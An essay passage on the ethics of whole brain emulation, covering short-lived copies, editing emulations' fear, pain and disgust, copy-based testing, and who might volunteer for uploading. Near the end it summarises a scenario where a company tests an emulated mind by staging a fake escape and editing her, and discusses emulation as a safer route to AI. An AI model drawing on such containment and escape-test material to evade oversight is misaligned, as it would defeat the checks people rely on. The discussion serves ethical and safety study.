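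Suppose an emulated woman had back pain for years before her scan, and her brother, who is still biological, now has it and stops working. She can't recall how it felt, and she may think he could keep working because she did. She might also blame him for not becoming an emulation. But her pain ended because she was emulated, not because she endured it, and he may have good reasons to refuse a procedure that destroys his brain.

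### Is ending a copy like forgetting a party?

Among emulations with recent backups, killing might come to seem more like stealing a few hours of someone's life. The restored victim could testify in court but would not remember the crime.

Robin Hanson expects emulations to make short-lived copies, which he calls spurs, to do a task and then end. In *An Interview of Robin Hanson On His New Book*, he told Michael Cerullo that a spur is like someone who takes a drug at the start of a party and will remember nothing of the party the next day. That person would probably not feel about to die as the party ended, but would expect to carry on the next day, having forgotten part of their history. Hanson said emulations could think of spurs in the same way, and he expects competition to favour those that do because spurs are very productive.

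The party comparison fits the original better than it fits the spur. The brain that was at the party wakes up the next morning, whereas the spur's model stops and the original, who carries on, never had the spur's experiences. The original therefore loses nothing they ever had. But the spur might have spent the afternoon solving a problem or falling in love, and might no longer want to end, whatever the original agreed to beforehand.

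Cerullo objected that emulations might share our idea of death, and that the answer partly depends on what personal identity really is. Hanson replied that 'There is no "reality" of personal identity' and that, within wide limits, we can choose what to count as ourselves. But if identity is a matter of choice, a spur that sees itself as a separate person is not mistaken either, and deleting it against its will would be much harder to describe as forgetting.

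Competition could make Hanson's attitude common without making it right, since employers would also profit from workers who did not mind being mistreated. In the comments on Caplan's review, a reader suggested switching an emulated chef on for one recipe and then off. Hanson answered that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. That reason for keeping a good chef would not protect one who had nothing more to learn.

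The length of the copy's life matters too. It is fairly easy to think of losing an hour as forgetting, but much harder to think of losing ten years that way when the copy has raised a child in that time. There is no obvious point at which the loss stops being like forgetting, so a law that allowed spurs would need an arbitrary time limit.

Copying would also make it harder for us to recognise each other as the same people over time, which Hart thought all law and morality relied on. If a man made a promise and then copied himself, it would be unclear which of them had to keep it. If one copy later killed someone, a court would have to decide whether to punish the others.

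### People who have no backup

Someone who accepted all of Hanson's reasoning should still think it very wrong to kill a biological person. Ending a spur can count as forgetting only because somebody survives who remembers everything up to the moment of copying, and there is no such survivor when a biological person dies. An emulation could consistently treat ending a spur as routine and killing a human as the worst of crimes.

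People are not always so consistent. An emulated man who had ended thousands of spurs might stop taking death seriously, and the empathy gap could make this worse. According to McDonnell and colleagues, people who are not afraid underestimate how severe fear is. If he no longer feared for his own life, he might not realise how much he frightened a biological woman when he threatened her life.

An invulnerable mind might still protect vulnerable ones. People who feel little fear are not necessarily callous, and people often protect others from dangers they do not share, as when adults who can swim watch toddlers near a pool. But those adults see toddlers often and know how easily toddlers drown, whereas fast emulations might rarely deal with biological people, whose replies would seem to take hours. Hume thought that people extend justice further as societies have more to do with each other,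 which suggests that regular contact would help.

Carelessness may be a greater danger than cruelty. Suppose a driver can save time by taking a risk that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing both the driver and a pedestrian. A human driver who cares only about himself still has a reason to slow down, and this protects the pedestrian too. An emulated driver with a backup from that morning would risk only a few hours of memory and a robot body. To be as careful as the selfish human, she would have to care about pedestrians or face a heavy penalty for hitting one.

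## Should an emulation's disgust, pain, fear and impatience be kept, retuned or removed?

An engineer could make the emulated driver careful again by restoring the fear she had when a crash could kill her, or remove what is left of that fear, since it now protects little more than a few hours of memory. Disgust, pain and impatience raise the same choice. An emulation may be better off without a motivation, but only if the motivation's sole use was to protect against a danger that is now gone.

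### Why has evolution not done it already?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) argue that anyone who wants to alter human nature should be able to explain why, if the change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. An engineer who has no explanation should be wary, because changes to complicated systems that nobody fully understands often backfire.

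*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) describes three kinds of good answer. One is altered tradeoffs, where natural selection balanced costs and benefits under conditions that no longer hold. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used even more could be a serious disadvantage. Most people in rich countries can now spare the calories, so a treatment that gave them more mental energy would meet the challenge even if it made them eat more.

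Another answer is evolutionary incapacity, meaning that natural selection could not have produced the trait. Selection cannot give an animal a titanium skeleton, however useful one might be. People might be healthier with no appendix, but a smaller appendix gets infected more easily than a large one, so selection can't remove it in small steps. Bostrom and colleagues warn that selection must have been unable to produce the trait itself, not just unable to use the engineer's method. No animal could have a software switch for fear, but island animals lost much of their fear without one. An engineer therefore can't appeal to incapacity to justify removing fear, but can do so to justify matching fear to the age of a person's last backup, because no animal has ever had a backup.

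The remaining answer is value discordance: natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but people also want other things. This is why contraceptives pass the test easily. Bostrom and colleagues think that anxiety, jealousy and despair may have helped our ancestors reproduce, and that a treatment reducing some of these feelings would pass too. The engineer must still be able to say how the change would have disadvantaged our ancestors, and be willing to accept that disadvantage.

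A change may also be good for the person but bad for everyone else, or the reverse. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Extra compassion may have harmed our ancestors when enemies they spared came back to defeat them, but it could benefit society. Removing the driver's fear could have the opposite result, making her life more pleasant but the road more dangerous for pedestrians.

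Emulation looks like an unusually strong case of altered tradeoffs, because a body that cannot be hurt rules out the infection and injury that modern life has only made less common. The table applies the challenge to an emulation with such a body. Bostrom and colleagues were writing about biological people, so the verdicts are inferences from the evidence on each motivation.

| Motivation | Original benefit | What remains of it | Other uses of the same circuits | Verdict and confidence |
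|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | Avoiding infection and inbreeding | Almost nothing | Some judgments about purity; sensing the state of the body | Retune, by weakening disgust at food and dirt (moderate) |
| Pain | Escaping injuries, resting them and learning from them | Nothing in a virtual body, but a good deal in a robot | Understanding other people's pain; caring about one's own body | Retune, by making pain brief and mild (moderate) |
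| Fear | Avoiding predators, accidents and violence | Much of it, for threats a person can foresee, such as fraud or deletion | Learning whom to trust; noticing other people's fear | Keep, but treat phobias (fairly high) |
| Impatience | Collecting rewards before death | Very little, if backups are good | Meeting urgent needs; allowing for broken promises | Keep at first (low) |

Confidence is lowest for impatience because the explanations for it conflict. Bostrom and colleagues say that an engineer faced with conflicting explanations should apply the challenge to each one separately, then weigh the results by how likely each explanation is. If people are impatient because their ancestors often died before a reward arrived, a safe emulation has little use for impatience. If they are impatient because their ancestors could turn early food into muscle, a newly copied emulation with no savings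 still has a use for it. The risk of death seems to account for only a small part of human impatience, so the second kind of explanation deserves more weight. An employer could also put off paying a very patient emulation.

### Circuits with more than one use

A motivation is worth keeping if this sum is positive:

value of a motivation = protection from danger + other uses − cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear provides 90 units of protection and does 20 units of harm through worry and wasted time. If its other benefits add 5 units, its net value is 75 while the danger lasts and −15 once the danger has gone. If they add 40, its net value falls from 110 to 20, and fear is still worth keeping. Deciding whether to keep fear after the danger has gone therefore requires estimates of both its harm and its other benefits.

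Bostrom and colleagues recognise this problem in the case of sleep. They advise caution about a drug that would let people sleep less. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has other functions that biologists poorly understand. They also mention that "Doogie" mice, which researchers engineered to have better memories, turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

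Changing one motivation without affecting others could be hard. The insula, for example, may be involved in N.K.'s loss of disgust, in pain asymbolia and in the anxiety of the mice with racing hearts. An engineer who silenced an emulation's insula to relieve pain might also weaken disgust and alter fear.

Asking why a feeling evolved can also miss uses of it that people value. For example, someone may use their own experience of pain to understand a friend's, even if natural selection never favoured pain for that reason.

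The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan have criticised the test as based on the assumption that evolution makes everything as good as it can be. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the test is meant to find places where evolution falls short, and that anyone who overrates evolution will merely reject some good changes. This reply is fair, but removing a whole motivation carries the opposite risk of approving a bad change. Bostrom and colleagues drop their special warning once they have found one sufficient reason why a trait would not have evolved, although they accept that there may be others and that ordinary caution still applies. When a circuit has several uses, one reason is not enough to justify dropping the warning.

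### Changing the body, the signals or the brain

The mildest option is to leave the brain model alone and give the emulation a realistic body with limits on pain and injury. A woman who touched a hot stove would still feel pain and learn from her mistake, but the pain could never get worse than a stubbed toe, and the burn would heal by evening. The weakness is that someone controls the pain limit. If her employer does, they could threaten to raise it, as Caplan feared. She would be safer if nobody could raise it without her agreement.

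A designer could instead weaken the body's signals. Halving nausea might make her less fussy about food, and a calmer virtual heart might make her less anxious. This method is less precise, because the same signals serve several purposes. Weakening all the signals could leave her like Sollier's patient, who said he did not feel alive.

Editing the brain model could in theory be the most precise option, and it may be the only one that helps with pain that starts in the brain, such as some phantom limb pain. But it also carries the greatest risk of side effects, at least until researchers know what else each circuit does.

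The options also differ in how easily someone could undo them. An operator could instantly restore full pain to a virtual body, but could not remove what the woman had learned in the meantime. After ten years with harmless stoves, she might burn herself badly on the first day. A brain edit is harder to reverse. Restoring her from an old backup would erase every memory she had formed since the edit. Changing the edited circuits back would spare her memories, but the old settings might no longer suit the rest of her brain after it had adapted to the edit for years.

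She might not want to go back, either. Without fear, she wouldn't be afraid of staying that way, though before the edit she might have refused it simply because it frightened her. Asking her only afterwards would therefore favour the edit, and asking her only beforehand might favour refusing it. She could agree in advance to a trial of a few months that ends automatically, then decide again with her fear restored and her memories of the trial intact. This works only if she still accepts the agreement after the edit. If she begs to stay fearless, the engineer has to override either her or the earlier self who agreed to the trial.

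### Testing an edit on a copy

Researchers testing a drug on biological people have to compare different people, or the same person at different times. With emulations, they could copy a woman, edit one copy and leave the other alone. Any difference that kept appearing when they repeated this would be due to the edit. They could also study slow effects quickly, though each copy would live through all of that time as a test subject. At a thousand times human speed, a century would take about five weeks.

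Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, tell a story about how badly such testing could go. In 2080 a company called OpenMind creates Emma from an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, then spends millions of subjective years adjusting her until she can think coherently. To try to make sure that she is safe, it tricks her into believing that she has escaped and watches what she does. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also makes her feel stress, anxiety or fear whenever she thinks an unwelcome thought, until she stops thinking it, and gives her a strong aversion to examining her own values.

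Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. OpenMind makes Emma suffer, deceives her and brainwashes her. It creates her for its own purposes and deletes many earlier versions of her. It also spies on her, confines her, holds back her abilities, takes her labour without pay and gives her no say in the rules she lives under. Her mind has developed so differently from ours that she could also be harmed in ways no human can imagine. Her consent would not excuse much of this if OpenMind had produced it by deceiving and brainwashing her.

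OpenMind might offer to make up for Emma's suffering with pleasure. Bradley and Saad reply that punching a colleague is still wrong even if you once helped her get a pay rise, a comparison they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Pleasure for a later Emma would also do nothing for the Emmas the company had already deleted. They claim that it would be very hard to test an emulation while avoiding all these wrongs, but not that ethical testing is impossible.

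Testing a milder form of pain would be much gentler than what happens to Emma, but it would raise some of the same problems. A failed edit could leave the copy confused or in distress, and the researchers might then delete her. She would at least remember agreeing to the test before the copying, but she might change her mind once she found out which copy she was. Sandberg's reasoning about emulated mice implies that researchers should not assume they may run an experiment on her copy if an ethics committee would not allow it on the biological woman. They could start with changes to the virtual body, let the copy stop the test whenever she liked, and pay to keep her running afterwards.

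### Who would go first?

Even unedited emulations could differ from the general population in their motivations, because some kinds of people may be keener than others to be scanned. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, asked 952 people in Finland and the United States about a story in which a scientist uploads his mind. Tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

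In all four studies, people who valued purity more, for instance by agreeing that chastity is an important virtue, condemned the scientist more. The last two studies also measured disgust. People who were more easily disgusted by sex, such as by overhearing strangers have sex, approved of him less. In the third study, disgust at infection made no clear difference. People judged him about the same whether he moved his mind into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. On average, they did not find his actions very disgusting, rating them below 3 out of 7.

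Only one of the studies, with 221 people, measured death anxiety. People who feared death more were more likely to approve of uploading, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took disgust into account. The study is therefore weak evidence that uploading appeals to people who are afraid to die.

Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021), in *The dark path to eternal life*, gave a similar story to 1,007 English speakers to follow up a worry that selfish people might be the most eager to upload themselves and might then use their new abilities against everyone else. Approval of uploading correlated at −0.32 with sexual disgust and at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a calculating and manipulative outlook. People who score high on Machiavellianism agree with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way".

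The researchers predicted a link with psychopathy, but the link they found was weak and disappeared when they adjusted their statistical model. They turned to Machiavellianism afterwards, so that result needs repeating. They still conclude that it supports the worry.

Approving of uploading is different from volunteering for it. The questions asked whether the scientist had acted morally and whether he deserved punishment, and someone can think that mountaineers do nothing wrong without wanting to climb. But suppose that approval did measure eagerness perfectly, that the scores followed a normal curve, and that only the keenest 1% volunteered. On average, those volunteers would score 2.67 standard deviations above the mean for approval. Their other traits would then differ from the average by

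correlation × 2.67

By this estimate, the volunteers would score about 0.5 standard deviations higher on Machiavellianism and 0.85 lower on sexual disgust. Those differences would be noticeable, but most volunteers would still not be unusually manipulative. The real differences would probably be smaller, because approval is a poor measure of eagerness. The first people scanned might also be dying patients with little to lose, or workers an employer had picked.

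Beliefs could also affect who volunteers. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023), which used the same 1,007 people, found that those who didn't believe in an afterlife rated their approval of the scientist at 4.58 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.91 among believers. People who felt that their lives mattered in the wider universe also approved less. If approval does translate into volunteering, a visitor to the first society of emulations might meet people who rarely felt disgust or thought about souls, and conclude that losing their bodies had changed them. To check, the visitor would need to compare each emulation with the same person before the scan.

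### Selection among copies

Differences among the first people scanned could grow quickly once copying began. Hanson told Cerullo that competition would favour attitudes that make emulations productive. He thinks the present is unusual because wealth lets people act on their preferences even when this is inefficient. He argues that competition gave people less choice for most of history, and he expects it to do so again.

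Copying can change a population far faster than ordinary evolution. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1%. Spreading from 0.01% of a population to half of it takes about 9,200 generations, or some 230,000 years if each generation lasts 25 years. Now suppose that one emulation in 10,000 has some trait that employers like, and that in each round they make twice as many copies of emulations with it as of others. The trait spreads to half the population when

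2ⁿ = 9,999

which happens by the 14th round. If there is one round a month, this takes little more than a year. Even with an advantage of only 10%, it would take 97 rounds, or about eight years. These calculations assume that copies keep the trait and that employers do not change their minds.

Employers might also choose when to copy someone. Hanson suggests that emulations could remember a life of mostly leisure, because the copies that worked did not pass on their memories, and that they could let this mislead them. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a good holiday. An employer could likewise copy a nervous man only on his calmest mornings, so that few of his copies would show much fear even though nobody had edited it.

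Fear of deletion may be both the fear most worth keeping and the one employers would most like to avoid. An emulation that fears deletion has a reason to arrange backups and question its contract. It might also refuse to make the short-lived copies that Hanson calls spurs, so competition could favour people who do not mind being deleted. Competition could also favour impatience, if fast copying brought an advantage. Hanson told Cerullo that preventing such changes would require strong global coordination, which he doubts we are capable of.

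Selection, unlike editing, limits employers to the motivations that scanned people already have or can learn, and very few people resemble S.M. or Jo Cameron. But an employer who found one such person willing to be scanned could copy that person as many times as the hardware allowed.

### Are human motives safer?

Some researchers see emulation as a safer route to powerful artificial intelligence. An AI built from scratch might have goals that conflict with human survival, and its engineers might not find out in time. An emulation of a decent person would begin with that person's affections and sense of right and wrong, and other people could understand its motives and bargain with it. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argued that a world of emulations would not be stable but might help in building safe AI.

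The argument depends on an emulation staying much like the person who was trusted, but not on every human motivation surviving intact. People without pain can be kind, S.M. has never been convicted of a crime, and an emulation that stopped minding rotten food would hardly threaten anyone. Several changes at once, however, could make an emulation too different from the original person. For example, a manipulative volunteer might lose the fear of punishment, stop feeling cold or pain, and be copied thousands of times because he worked hard. Our long experience of manipulative people includes none who had nothing to fear.

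Safety measures could also weaken the assumption. OpenMind tests and edits Emma to make her safe, but this also makes her less like any human whose behaviour we can predict. An unedited emulation might be easier to understand, though it would still have ordinary human faults such as ambition and resentment.

Another worry is that emulation research might speed up other AI by revealing how the brain works. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that this need not happen, since researchers may be able to copy a brain without understanding its algorithms. But editing disgust or fear safely would require much of that understanding. A project that wanted to avoid helping its rivals would therefore have a reason to leave an emulation's motives alone and change only its virtual body.

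Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends on the order of discoveries. They think emulation would be safer if it came soon, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. That advantage may already be shrinking, since the main barrier now seems to be data rather than hardware, and fast computers could be plentiful by the time the first human scan is ready. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. Early emulations would probably also keep more of their original motives, because nobody would know how to edit them well.

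Their other main concern is computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can protect their processing time from thieves, and in that case they tentatively favour developing it openly, with free software that anyone can inspect. If processing time is easy to steal, emulation could destabilise relations between countries, and openness might make matters worse. Poor security would also undermine any decision about which motives to keep, because a thief who copied the woman at the stove could remove the limit on her pain, edit out her fear of strangers and run her on a thousand stolen machines.
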